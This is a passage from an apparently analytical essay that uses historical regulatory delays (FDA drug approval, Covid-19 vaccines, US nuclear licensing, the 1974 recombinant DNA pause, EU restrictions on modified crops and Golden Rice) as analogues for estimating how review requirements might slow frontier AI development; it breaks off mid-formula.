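The gains to patients followed the same pattern. The American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015) summarises data showing that survival improved from 1973 to 2003 for both the more and the less deadly blood cancers, but among other cancers it improved mainly for the deadliest.

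Budish and colleagues estimate that each additional year between invention and sale reduces research investment by 7–23%. They calculate that American patients diagnosed in 2003 alone lost about 890,000 years of life because of these lags. Public funders also ran fewer trials for patients who lived longer, so a failure of private incentives does not explain all of the loss. The drop was steeper for private trials, and publicly funded researchers ran essentially all of the roughly 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a known sponsor.

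The 7–23% range allows a rough check on Peltzman. Development took about two years before 1962 and most of a decade by the mid-1970s. If each of six extra years reduced investment by 7–23%, investment would fall by 35–79% in total. Peltzman observed a 61% fall in new chemical entities, which is within that range, so longer development could plausibly have caused a fall of that size. This does not settle the dispute, because the 7–23% estimate comes from cancer trials in later decades, research spending does not translate directly into drugs, and the 1962 law may not have caused all of the extra years.

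AI companies depend less on patents than drug companies do, but their models also lose value as rivals overtake them. A review that holds back one company's model shortens the period in which that model can earn a premium. If every company faces the same review, that period starts later but may not get shorter, so the effect on investment would be smaller. A forecaster who counts only the days of review would miss any effect on investment.

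### User fees, deadlines and staff

Review time is easier to measure than missing drugs, because the FDA records when an application arrives and when it approves a drug. In 1991, approval took 24.2 months on average. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their applications, and in return the agency accepted targets for how quickly it would act. Steven Grossman, a policy consultant, said in BioSpace's *Rare disease reform, CMC risk, reshoring US trials top of mind* that the fees buy "timely reviews and more FDA reviewers", not approval.

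The FDA can meet a deadline by turning an application down and asking for more data, and the company then has to try again. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts (PDUFA)*, therefore measured the time to final approval, which fell to 14.2 months by 2002. Approval times had been falling by 1.7% a year before the law, and would have reached 20.4 months if that trend had continued. The researchers credit the law with the 6.2-month difference, about two-thirds of the ten-month drop, and find that much of the gain came in the first five years. Their estimate depends on the assumed trend, and if approval times would have fallen twice as fast without the law, it would account for only about three months.

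The law introduced fees, extra reviewers and deadlines together, so the figures do not show how much each contributed. Still, this dispute is about a few months in recorded data, while the one over the 1962 law is about hundreds of drugs that may never have existed.

Faster reviews could also mean worse ones. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimate that quicker access under the user-fee law was worth 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the harm at no more than 56,000, even assuming that the law caused every later safety withdrawal and that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody. But they calculated the benefit by converting economic gains estimated from drug sales into life-years, not by counting patients who lived longer, and their upper limit on harm leaves out dangerous drugs that stayed on the market.

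Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found in a 2008 *New England Journal of Medicine* study that the FDA approved many drugs just before its deadlines, and that those drugs later had more safety problems than others. Carpenter published corrected numbers after the FDA pointed out errors. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, the corrected numbers showed that 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 later had severe safety problems, such as a withdrawal or the FDA's strongest warning, compared with 5% of other drugs.

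At the lower rate, four or five of the 88 would have had such problems, compared with about 13 that did, so the finding rests on eight or nine drugs. Reviewers may also take longest over drugs with doubtful evidence, in which case the drugs themselves would explain the problems, not the deadline. Carpenter and other colleagues extended the work in 2012. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the follow-up contained errors and omitted obvious confounding factors, and that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant once they corrected for both. Deadlines clearly shortened reviews, but whether they made drugs less safe remains uncertain.

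In June 2025 the FDA launched a much faster review programme, which gave vouchers to selected drugs and aimed to review them within one to two months of a complete application. By November 2026, 22 drugs had received vouchers and 12 of them had won approval, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton*. Reuters reported that month that the FDA had quietly shelved the programme, but the agency says it is continuing.

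Compass Pathways, which has just applied for approval of a psilocybin treatment for depression, may lose its fast review. It had planned a US launch in the first half of 2027. A standard review would last until autumn 2027, although analysts at RBC expect the drug to qualify for priority review. After approval, the Drug Enforcement Administration and individual states would have to reclassify psilocybin before Compass could sell it, and a faster FDA review would not shorten that step.

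The FDA is also short of reviewers. Layoffs and early retirements in 2025 left it with more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026, according to *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026). The review deadlines still apply, so the shortage might not lengthen reviews at first. It could instead lead to missed deadlines, fewer meetings with companies or more requests for another round of data, and average review times would only partly show these effects. Congress has to renew the user-fee law by September 30, 2027, and the FDA has already proposed its performance goals for 2028 to 2032, according to RAPS's *PDUFA VIII*. If the law lapsed, the FDA would lose the money for reviewers.

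### Overlapping the steps for Covid-19 vaccines

The Covid-19 vaccines show how much time a regulator and companies can save while still running large trials. Moderna gave its vaccine to the first volunteer on March 16, 2020. The FDA authorised it for emergency use on December 18, nine months later, and had authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine a week earlier.

| Step | Usual order | Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 |
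|---|---|---|
| Animal tests | Before human trials | Some ran alongside the first human trials |
| Human trials | One phase after another | Pfizer and BioNTech put all three phases in one trial plan; Moderna began phase 3 on early phase 1 results |
| Large-scale manufacturing | After the trials succeed | Began while the trials were under way |
| Government review | After a complete application, over 10–12 months | About three weeks, for emergency use |

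Moderna began its phase 3 trial 133 days after the first phase 1 injection, though it planned to follow its phase 1 volunteers for a year after their second dose. If it had waited for all of those results, phase 3 would have started around May 2021, nine or ten months later than it did. Companies rarely wait that long, so this is an upper limit on the time saved by overlapping the trials.

The emergency review saved a similar amount of time. Pfizer and BioNTech applied on November 20, 2020 and received authorisation 21 days later, while a standard review would have ended between September and November 2021. The FDA granted the vaccine a full licence on August 23, 2021, 255 days after the emergency authorisation had allowed Americans to start using it.

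Because the companies manufactured doses early, Americans began receiving the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine three days after its authorisation. The US government had ordered 100 million doses from each company before either had phase 3 results. If the vaccines had failed, the companies would have thrown the doses away. Companies usually avoid that risk, so public money was partly responsible for the time saved.

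Some steps could not overlap. Researchers had to wait until enough volunteers caught the virus to compare the vaccinated group with the placebo group, which took only months because infections were so common. The FDA also wanted at least half of the participants to be followed for two months after their last dose. Pfizer announced its first phase 3 results on November 9 but waited for the safety data before applying.

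*Peltzman Revisited*, which applies Peltzman's kind of cost-benefit analysis to recent policy, finds that accelerated vaccine approval in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits". That finding depends on the pandemic, which made each month of delay extremely harmful. Overlapping the steps would probably save less time in a review of AI models than it did for vaccines, because AI companies already do much of their testing during training.

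## Licensing nuclear power plants

Drug rules lengthened development and probably discouraged some projects, but companies kept launching new medicines. In nuclear power, build times and costs rose together through the 1970s, and after 1979 no company began building a new reactor in the United States for three decades. Researchers still disagree about how much of this was due to regulation.

### Two reviews for each plant

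The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) licensed the first American reactors, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over in 1975. A utility needed approval twice. It first applied for a construction permit with a preliminary design, and the agency reviewed the site and the safety case and held a hearing. When the plant was nearly complete and the utility had spent most of the money, it applied for an operating licence and had to show that the finished plant met the agency's requirements.

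Those requirements could change between the two reviews. In 1971 a federal court ruled, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, that the AEC itself had to weigh each reactor's environmental effects. The AEC then rewrote its rules, affecting 88 reactors in permitting, construction or licensing, according to Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* The number of official guides on acceptable design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. New guides often applied to plants already under construction, so builders sometimes had to tear out finished work and redo it.

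In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the NRC added more requirements. About a third of the American fleet was under construction at the time, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*. Among those later finished, the median reactor took 2.2 times as long to build as earlier ones and cost 2.8 times as much before interest. Reactors finished in the 1960s had taken 40 to 60 months. By the late 1970s, 150 to 200 months was common.

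The accident does not explain the whole rise. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that costs rose by 190% among the 48 reactors that utilities began from 1967 onwards and finished before the accident. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs*, an AEC report had already found rising costs in March 1968, three years before the Calvert Cliffs ruling, and some of the increases affected every kind of power plant.

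Costs also varied widely under the same federal rules. Of two American reactors finished in 1986, Catawba 2 cost about €2,000 per kilowatt of capacity and Hope Creek cost €6,250 (Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel 2013, *Nuclear reactors’ construction costs*, published in a journal in 2015).

The most expensive reactor in their data, Shoreham on Long Island, cost about €8,500 per kilowatt and hardly ran. A commenter on Pielke's post, who says he was the NRC's project manager for Shoreham, recalls that it never exceeded 5% power. The utility had to put up a new building for its emergency generators because the original supplier had ignored quality rules, and the county and the governor refused to take part in evacuation planning. Either problem could stop a finished plant from operating, though neither came from a change in the NRC's technical rules.

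### Countries where costs rose less

Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, or 58% of all reactors built worldwide. Two of them worked at the Breakthrough Institute, whose summary, *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, calls the United States an outlier and concludes that nuclear power has "no inherent cost escalation trend".

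The table combines average build times from Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel with costs that Pielke takes from Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus. The costs are in 2010 dollars per kilowatt and exclude interest.

| Country | Average build time | Cost trend |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 9.3 years | About $1,000 in the 1960s, up to nearly $11,000 after 1979 |
| France | 6.5 years | Modest rises within each design series, larger ones between series |
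| Japan | 4.1 years | $1,300–2,400 in the 1970s, $2,200–5,700 later |
| South Korea | 4.9 years | $3,500 for the first reactor, about $1,800–2,100 for the latest |

In *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) object to leaving interest out of construction costs, because construction takes years and utilities have to finance it. They point out that South Korea is the only country in the data where costs clearly fell in the modern era, and that its figures come from the national utility and have not been independently audited. For France, they calculate that the official figures omit €10 billion of construction costs.

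Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues, in *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors*, also note that the paper they criticize counts between 24 and 28 South Korean reactors, depending on the passage. Some of those reactors may have been unfinished, in which case their costs were estimates. More than 97% of the 180 reactors in their own sample went over budget.

The Breakthrough Institute now offers the data for download, which answers a complaint that nobody could check it, but the Korean figures are still not independent. The claim that costs fell in South Korea therefore remains doubtful. The differences in build time are more reliable, because Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel took them from the International Atomic Energy Agency's reactor database. Japanese and Korean builders finished reactors in about half the time American builders took, so the technology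 can be built faster than it was in the United States. However, these countries differed from the United States in more than their safety rules. A single utility builds and runs all of South Korea's reactors, and from 1984 it repeated one standard design.

### How much did regulation cause?

Longer construction raises costs, but a difficult project also takes longer, so a simple correlation cannot show which causes which. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel estimated two equations together for 128 American and French observations:

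ln(cost) = α × ln(build time) + other factors

ln(build time) = β × ln(expected growth in electricity demand) + other factors

They used expected demand to isolate the effect of construction time on cost. A utility that expects demand to grow quickly wants its plant sooner, but the expectation should not otherwise change the plant's cost. In their main estimate, α is about 1.9, so a build that takes 10% longer costs about 20% more, even before interest. When they also account for the number of nuclear patents, α falls to about 1.1 and the extra cost to 11%. The method fails if fast-growing demand also raises suppliers' prices in ways that the wage and cement price data don't capture.

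The estimates imply that the Three Mile Island accident lengthened American reactor construction by about 31% and raised costs mainly through that extra time. Utilities that expected less growth in demand also took longer to build. The second reactor of a model cost about 12% less than the first, but only if the same firm managed both projects. Countries that built fewer designs at once also built faster. A comparison of six countries implies that South Korea's degree of standardisation would have shortened American construction by 14–22%, closing less than half of the gap in construction time between the two countries.

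*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) found that indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72% of the rise in cost of one standard American design between 1976 and 1987. The database behind this figure lists new safety rules, repeated redesign, rework and low morale as causes, but does not show how much each contributed.

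To get further, Eash-Gates and colleagues modelled the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material inside:

cost per watt = sum over materials of (V ÷ Q) × (f·p + w ÷ v)

Here *V* is the volume of the structure, *Q* the plant's output, *f* the share of each material, *p* its price, *w* the hourly wage and *v* the volume a worker puts in place per hour. The researchers divided each cost increase among the variables according to how much each had changed. For example, if labour costs doubled because workers took 1.6 times as long to put in place the same volume and the walls became 1.25 times as thick, the slowdown would account for ln 1.6 ÷ ln 2, or 68%, of the increase.

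From 1976 to 1987 the design stayed the same, but the amount of steel workers installed per hour fell by 40% and the amount of concrete by 50%. After 1987 most of the cost increase came from a new design with a steel shell five times as thick. Eash-Gates and colleagues judge that about 30% of the cost increase from 1976 to 2017 came from safety staff and inspections interfering with work on site, about 30% from research and design, and the remaining 40% or so from worsening performance that no safety rule had directly required.

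The 30% probably understates the effect of regulation. It leaves out design changes partly meant to improve safety and the slowdown from stricter quality standards, both of which the researchers counted under research and design. The building's direct costs were only 3–4% of the cost of a whole plant, so the 30% may not apply to the rest.

Touran (2020), a nuclear engineer, estimates that retrofits raised capital costs by about 28%. Regulation accounted for 62% of that increase, including 12% from the Three Mile Island accident, and the rest came from retrofits that utilities chose to make to improve operations. Regulation was clearly a large cause of the rise in costs, but none of these studies supports attributing the whole rise to it.

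### Vogtle 3 and 4, from application to operation

Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia are the only American reactors begun and finished this century. Their owners used a newer procedure that combines the construction permit and operating licence in one decision before construction. It was meant to prevent another Shoreham. The table covers Unit 3.

| Stage | Dates | Months | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
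| NRC reviews the licence application | March 2008 to February 2012 | 46 | 25% |
| Preparation before the first concrete for the reactor | February 2012 to March 2013 | 13 | 7% |
| Construction, testing and start-up | March 2013 to July 2023 | 125 | 68% |
| Total | | 184 | 100% |

Unit 4 followed in April 2024. The owners had also applied for a site permit in 2006, so some preparation and review happened before the date in the first row. If the NRC had decided within 18 months and construction had started earlier by the same amount, Unit 3 would have opened 28 months sooner, shortening the timeline by 15%.

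When Unit 3 was licensed, its owners planned to open it in 2016. It opened seven years late, a delay almost twice as long as the licence review. Pielke cites a US Energy Department report that attributes the delay to incomplete engineering when construction began, late and unfinished modules, components that failed 40–80% of their tests, and workers who were inexperienced after a 30-year gap in construction. Strict quality requirements contributed to the rework, so regulation also accounted for some of the construction time. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that workers at Vogtle and at V.C. Summer, a South Carolina project with the same reactor design, placed concrete 8 to 13 times more slowly than industry guidelines assumed.

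The two reactors cost about $35 billion, compared with an initial estimate of $14 billion. Pielke puts the cost without interest at $10,800 per kilowatt, or about $24 billion in total, so roughly $11 billion probably went on financing.

### How delay compounds

A reactor earns nothing until it runs, but the utility pays interest on everything it has spent in the meantime. The table shows how this interest adds up for a plant that costs $5 billion before interest, assuming spending is spread evenly over construction and the interest rate is 8%. The last column also assumes that a longer build raises the cost before interest, using the lower of Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel's two estimates.

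| Build time | Interest as share of total | Total, fixed construction cost | Total, construction cost rises with time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 19% | $6.1 billion | $6.1 billion |
| 10 years | 35% | $7.7 billion | $16 billion |
| 15 years | 48% | $9.7 billion | $31 billion |

The last column extends the estimate to very long delays, so it is only a rough guide. The interest shares are realistic, since Gilbert and colleagues cite an average of 46% for American reactors.

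The cost of a delay depends on its timing as much as its length. If work on the ten-year plant in the example stops for a year just before completion, interest adds about $640 million. The same stop after the first year adds about $90 million, and a year's wait before the utility has spent anything adds none. A long review before construction therefore costs much less than a short one that holds up a finished plant.

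Higher costs then reduce orders. A utility with a half-built plant compares the remaining cost with the plant's value, so it may finish a reactor it would not order again. If the remaining cost is too high, it abandons the project, as the owners of V.C. Summer did in 2017 after spending $9 billion. Koomey and colleagues note that 40% of American cancellations came before Three Mile Island, when utilities already faced rising costs and uncertain demand.

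With fewer orders, firms have less chance to repeat a design, and welders, engineers and suppliers move to other work. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2020) describes recent Western projects as rebuilding supply chains after the long break in construction. The first reactor after such a break is slow and expensive to build, which discourages the next order. A review of a few years can end a programme this way if it pushes costs above what buyers will pay. Pass-through can then be far above one. An AI company, by contrast, may recover part of a pause by using the chips that accumulate during it.

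### Faster reviews in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), directing the NRC to decide on applications to build and operate new reactors within 18 months. Caps on the hourly fees the NRC charges applicants would enforce the deadline. The order also called for strict limits on when the NRC may demand design changes during construction. These limits might save more time than faster reviews.

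The NRC was due to finish rewriting its rules by November 2026. In May its chairman conceded that some of them would be late, according to Power Magazine's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026). A rule that sets deadlines for contested hearings applies to cases announced on or after December 3, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

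The NRC issued three construction permits for advanced reactors in 2026:

- **Kemmerer, Wyoming (March).** TerraPower applied in March 2024. The NRC completed its technical review in under 18 months, nine months faster than planned, according to Power Magazine's *A Historic First*, but the permit came 24 months after the application. TerraPower expects to finish construction in February 2031.
- **Clinch River, Tennessee (September).** The review took 14 months, according to *NRC Approves Construction of Nation's First Small Modular Reactor* (2026). The Tennessee Valley Authority already had a site permit from 2019.
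- **Long Mott, Texas (November).** The NRC kept to an 18-month schedule. The chemical company Dow, which would use the power, says the permit is not a final decision to build, according to August (2026), in *Reactor Permits Pile Up Under Trump*.

All three plants still need operating licences, so their owners face the old two-step process. The nine months saved at Kemmerer are about a tenth of the time from application to planned completion, and a delay like Vogtle's would be many times longer than that saving.

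Faster reviews may also miss problems. Tan (2026) reports in *Feds greenlight TerraPower nuclear construction in southwest Wyoming* that the Union of Concerned Scientists has criticised Kemmerer's sodium coolant. NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency was losing its most experienced staff, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule*.

Technology companies want reactors to power AI data centres, but plants that open in the 2030s would come too late to affect the arrival of an Automated Coder in 2028.

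### Does AI development have the same features?

AI companies also invest heavily before they earn anything back, but most of the money buys chips, which can serve customers while training stops, whereas a half-built reactor has no other use. The two cases are more similar if a rule leaves chips idle. Belrose cites a rate at which the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years. At that rate, idle chips lose about 24% of their value in a year, and 8% interest raises the loss to about a third. The combined loss over six weeks is about 4%, which a leading company could probably absorb.

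Training runs are also less exposed to changing rules than reactor projects, because they last weeks or months. American regulators added about 17 guides a year in the 1970s. At that pace, about 170 new guides would appear during a ten-year reactor project and about six during a four-month training run. An AI company can often respond to a new rule by retraining part of a model or adding a filter, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, while a reactor builder may have to demolish concrete. A rule that required a company to repeat pre-training would be more comparable to the reactor case.

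Skills and knowledge would probably survive a short pause, because algorithms remain in code and papers, and researchers can move to safety work and back. But during a halt of a decade or more, such as the one Scher and colleagues propose, researchers would change careers and chip makers would build fewer factories, so progress might resume more slowly than before.

Demand also differs. When growth in electricity use slowed, American utilities could rely on coal or build nothing, whereas AI companies have fast-growing revenue and rivals who gain from any delay. But if reviews took so long that each model was out of date before its release, investors might stop paying for larger training runs, much as utilities stopped ordering reactors.

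The American halt did not stop nuclear power elsewhere, just as an American pause alone would not stop AI development in China. China's nuclear generation has grown roughly eightfold, possibly more, in two decades, and Pielke expects its capacity to overtake America's within about ten years.

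## Recombinant DNA and genetically modified crops

Other countries could keep building nuclear plants after the United States stopped. Genetic engineering has had both a nearly worldwide pause and a regional halt like the American one. In 1974 molecular biologists around the world stopped certain experiments for about seven months. From late 1998 to 2004 the European Union approved no new genetically modified crops, while farmers elsewhere planted more of them every year.

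### The experiments that stopped

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. They use an enzyme to cut the pieces so that their ends stick together, then put the result into a bacterium, usually *Escherichia coli*, which copies the added gene each time it divides. By October 1973, John Morrow, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer in California had copied frog DNA this way, according to Yi's *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025).

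The choice of bacterium caused much of the worry, because *E. coli* lives in the human gut and can exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, had planned to give it genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He put the experiment off in autumn 1971, after a colleague telephoned to object. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

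- **Type 1** would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that those strains did not already have. It also covered new combinations of resistance to medically useful drugs.
- **Type 2** would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria or other cells.

The letter asked scientists to weigh carefully, but not defer, any plan to put other animal DNA into bacteria. Much recombinant work could therefore continue, including the kind that later led to bacterial insulin. The signatories acknowledged that nobody had demonstrated any danger and that the deferral would postpone or even end some worthwhile experiments.

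The letter appeared in *Science* on July 26, 1974, and the pause ended 216 days later, on February 27, 1975. By then, Berg's own tumour-virus experiment had been on hold for more than three years.

### Why almost everyone complied

In *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995), Berg and his fellow organiser Maxine Singer recall that scientists "universally observed" the pause. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* uses the same words, so it may not be independent confirmation. Nobody inspected laboratories, but the field was small and its members met constantly, so a secret experiment would have been hard to publish, and without publication it would have been of little use to the scientist.

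Several features made compliance easier. Boyer and Cohen, who had developed the method and had the most to gain from using it, signed the letter, so laboratories that stopped did not expect to fall behind them. The letter covered a limited set of experiments and called for an international meeting early in 1975, so people knew roughly when the pause would end. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama stopped Type 1 experiments he was already running and urged tighter restrictions than the letter did.

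There was also little money at stake. Boyer founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976, 14 months after the pause ended. But commercial interest was already growing when Stanford applied for a patent on the technique in November 1974, while its scientists were observing the pause.

### Asilomar and the rules that followed

About 150 scientists, some 60 of them from outside the United States, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. The most detailed account is *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* by Fredrickson (1991), who directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) when it wrote the rules that followed. On the last morning the biologist Sydney Brenner proposed a vote on the statement "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over", and an overwhelming majority agreed. Only four or five people, including Cohen and James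 Watson, then opposed the full set of recommendations. Both men had signed the 1974 letter. Watson later called the moratorium "a silly emotional response", according to the magazine Distillations.

A longer pause would have taught the biologists little, because the experiments they had deferred were the ones most likely to show whether the danger was real. To get around this, Brenner promoted using bacteria and viruses so weakened that they could not survive outside the laboratory. Lawyers at the meeting warned that courts and government agencies would step in. According to Fredrickson, the warning strengthened the scientists' resolve to settle the matter themselves.

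The day after the meeting, an NIH committee adopted the recommendations as interim rules for laboratories with federal funding. The full guidelines followed in July 1976. They gave each kind of experiment two safety levels:

- **Physical containment** ran from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, with airlocks, protective clothing and showers on leaving.
- **Biological containment** ran from EK1, a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, to EK3. At EK2 only about one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory, and EK3 required feeding tests in animals to confirm the strain's safety.

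| Period | What applied | Length |
|---|---|---|
| July 1974 to February 1975 | Voluntary pause on Types 1 and 2 | 7 months |
| February 1975 to July 1976 | Interim rules from Asilomar | About 16 months |
| July 1976 to end of 1978 | Full NIH guidelines, before their first substantial relaxation | About 30 months |

The pause therefore took up only about an eighth of the period in which biologists worked under restrictions. For the rest of it, some laboratories worked more slowly and a few experiments remained banned. P4 laboratories were scarce, so a high containment rating could stop a project as effectively as a ban.

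The NIH relaxed the rules as evidence accumulated. A meeting at Falmouth in 1977 concluded that the standard laboratory strain was unlikely to become a dangerous gut microbe. Biologists also discovered that genes of higher organisms contain interruptions that bacteria cannot edit out, so a stray animal gene would rarely work in a bacterium. Congress had passed none of the bills it debated, so the NIH could amend its guidelines without a new law. Berg and Singer write that by 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated, after millions had caused no documented harm to public health.

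### What happened to bacterial insulin

Human insulin made in bacteria was the first medical product of recombinant DNA. The race to make it began after the pause, and the NIH guidelines affected the race more than the pause did. The guidelines required a P4 laboratory for cloning the natural human gene, because scientists feared that human DNA might carry hidden viruses.

The rules applied to federally funded work, so private companies did not have to follow them. Critics objected to this gap at a public hearing in 1976, and Stanford responded by promising to require companies that licensed its patent to comply. In practice, the boundary between federally funded and private work was unclear, since Genentech's early work took place in Boyer's university laboratory.

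In early 1977, a team at the University of California, San Francisco broke the guidelines by cloning the rat insulin gene with a plasmid, a small ring of bacterial DNA, that the NIH had not yet certified. The team learned of the mistake on February 4 but worked with the clones for about another month before destroying them. It then published the result, reporting that it had used a certified plasmid. The published experiment was complete only three weeks after that plasmid was certified, so some suspected that the team had not done it as described. If it had, complying with the rule delayed the team very little.

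Boyer avoided the problem by arranging in February 1977 for chemists at the City of Hope hospital to build an insulin gene from scratch. The guidelines did not cover synthetic genes in the same way as natural ones, since a synthetic gene contained only the sequence the chemists had put into it. Genentech produced a smaller human hormone by this method in December 1977 and insulin in August 1978, according to Invention & Technology's *The New Insulin*. It announced the insulin result in September, a few months before the NIH loosened its rules. Walter Gilbert's rival team, which worked with natural genes, had to use a P4 laboratory in Britain.

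Yi argues that without Asilomar a different team might have won the race to make human insulin in bacteria. The effect on the date is harder to establish. UCSF had the rat gene in bacteria about 18 months before Genentech made human insulin. If a team with no restrictions could have gone straight from that point to a bacterium that made the human hormone, the rules delayed human insulin by up to 18 months. This is a generous upper limit, because a bacterium can carry a gene without making its protein. If Genentech's synthetic gene was the quickest route even without the rules, they caused no delay.

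In 1978 a City of Hope diabetes specialist thought it might take two to five years to turn bacterially made insulin into a medicine, according to Time's *With a little help from E. coli*. It took four, with US approval in 1982. Part of that time was spent on questions that regulators had not yet answered. Irving Johnson of Eli Lilly, the manufacturer, writes that work began before federal guidelines existed for large-scale production.

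Berg and Singer say that useful products came later than scientists had predicted in 1975 because the experiments were harder than expected. They organised the pause, so they had a reason to play down the delay it caused, but the insulin dates support them. The pause lasted seven months, 7% of the time from the 1974 letter to the approval of insulin, and it did not forbid the work that insulin required. The National Library of Medicine says the pause "slowed progress briefly", which seems fair.

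The frontier AI companies of 2026 resemble the insulin teams of 1977 more than the biologists of 1974, because each company has rivals, investors and a commercial reward for being first. The insulin teams faced the same conditions and looked for routes the rules did not cover, and one of them kept working for a month after discovering a breach.

### Europe's halt on modified crops

Europe's halt was political, and no document like the 1974 letter started it. Companies that wanted to sell a modified crop in the EU needed approval from its member governments, which last came in October 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for tracing and labelling modified products. Applications remained pending for about five and a half years after the last approvals, until the EU allowed imports of a modified sweetcorn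 in May 2004.

The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. A WTO panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had applied a general moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003, causing "undue delay" in its approvals. It also found undue delay for 24 of the 27 individual products it examined. The panel did not decide whether the crops were safe. The EU had already resumed approvals by the time of the ruling, so the case could have shortened the halt only through the pressure it created before then.

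The halt could not delay the first commercial planting, because farmers outside Europe had been growing modified crops on a large scale since 1996. Worldwide planting still grew from about 28 million hectares in 1998 to 81 million in 2004, by the standard industry count. Spain, the main grower in the EU, planted roughly 58,000 hectares in 2004, or 0.07% of the world total, with maize that the EU had approved before the halt.

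Approvals resumed in 2004, but European farmers still grow almost no genetically modified crops, and since 2015 national governments have been able to ban cultivation of varieties that the EU has authorised. Zilberman, an agricultural economist who favours lighter rules, describes the crops as "practically banned" in most of Europe and Africa. The formal halt lasted less than six years, but the delay to ordinary use in Europe has passed 25 years, so a forecaster who counted only the years without approvals would have missed most of the delay.

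Europe's market also had some influence abroad, because exporters avoid crops that their customers may refuse. Monsanto, then the largest developer of modified seeds, shelved a herbicide-tolerant wheat in 2004 after North American growers worried about losing foreign buyers. Zilberman notes that farmers have not adopted the technology in major food crops such as wheat and rice, and he blames regulation and politics. Europe's restrictions may therefore have delayed some first uses elsewhere, but consumers outside Europe also resisted modified crops, so it is hard to isolate Europe's effect.

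### New EU rules for gene editing

The same pattern has appeared with gene editing, which makes small changes at chosen points in a plant's DNA. In July 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that edited plants fall under the rules for genetically modified organisms. The European Commission proposed lighter rules in July 2023, and negotiators for the member governments and the European Parliament reached a provisional deal in December 2025. The Parliament gave final approval on June 17, 2026, according to its announcement, *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026).

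The regulation divides edited plants into two categories, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels, bans in organic production*:

- **NGT-1** plants have a limited number of changes that could also have come from conventional breeding. Once the authorities have verified this, they treat the plants like conventional ones, although seed packets must carry a label. Plants that tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides cannot qualify.
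- **NGT-2** plants have larger or more complex changes. They still need a risk assessment and EU authorisation, and governments can still ban their cultivation.

Regulators will now look at the finished plant instead of the process that produced it. Berg and Singer asked for something similar in 1995, calling it scientifically indefensible to regulate precise genetic changes more strictly than the unknown ones from ordinary breeding.

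Calea Europeană's *Noi tehnici genomice* reports a 24-month transition, with most of the rules expected to apply from mid-2028, ten years after the court ruling. An industry coalition quoted in ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026) complains of more than eight years of negotiations, which must include the years before there was a proposal. An American company began selling oil from gene-edited soybeans in 2019. If European farmers can plant NGT-1 crops in 2028, they will be about nine years behind, but the EU will again not have delayed the first use.

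### Golden Rice

Europe's halt held back crops that farmers elsewhere were already growing, but Golden Rice has had no such established growing region. By 1999, researchers had a prototype with added genes that make the grain produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and Golden Rice is meant for poor countries where people eat little besides rice. Regulators in the United States, Canada and Australia later cleared it as food, but few people there need it, so those approvals did little for its intended users. The Philippines approved cultivation in 2021, and a court revoked the permit in 2024.

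Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, estimated what the delay had cost India. They assumed that farmers could have had the rice in 2002 and calculated the loss from starting ten years later:

loss = *B* × (1 − e^(−μ*a*))

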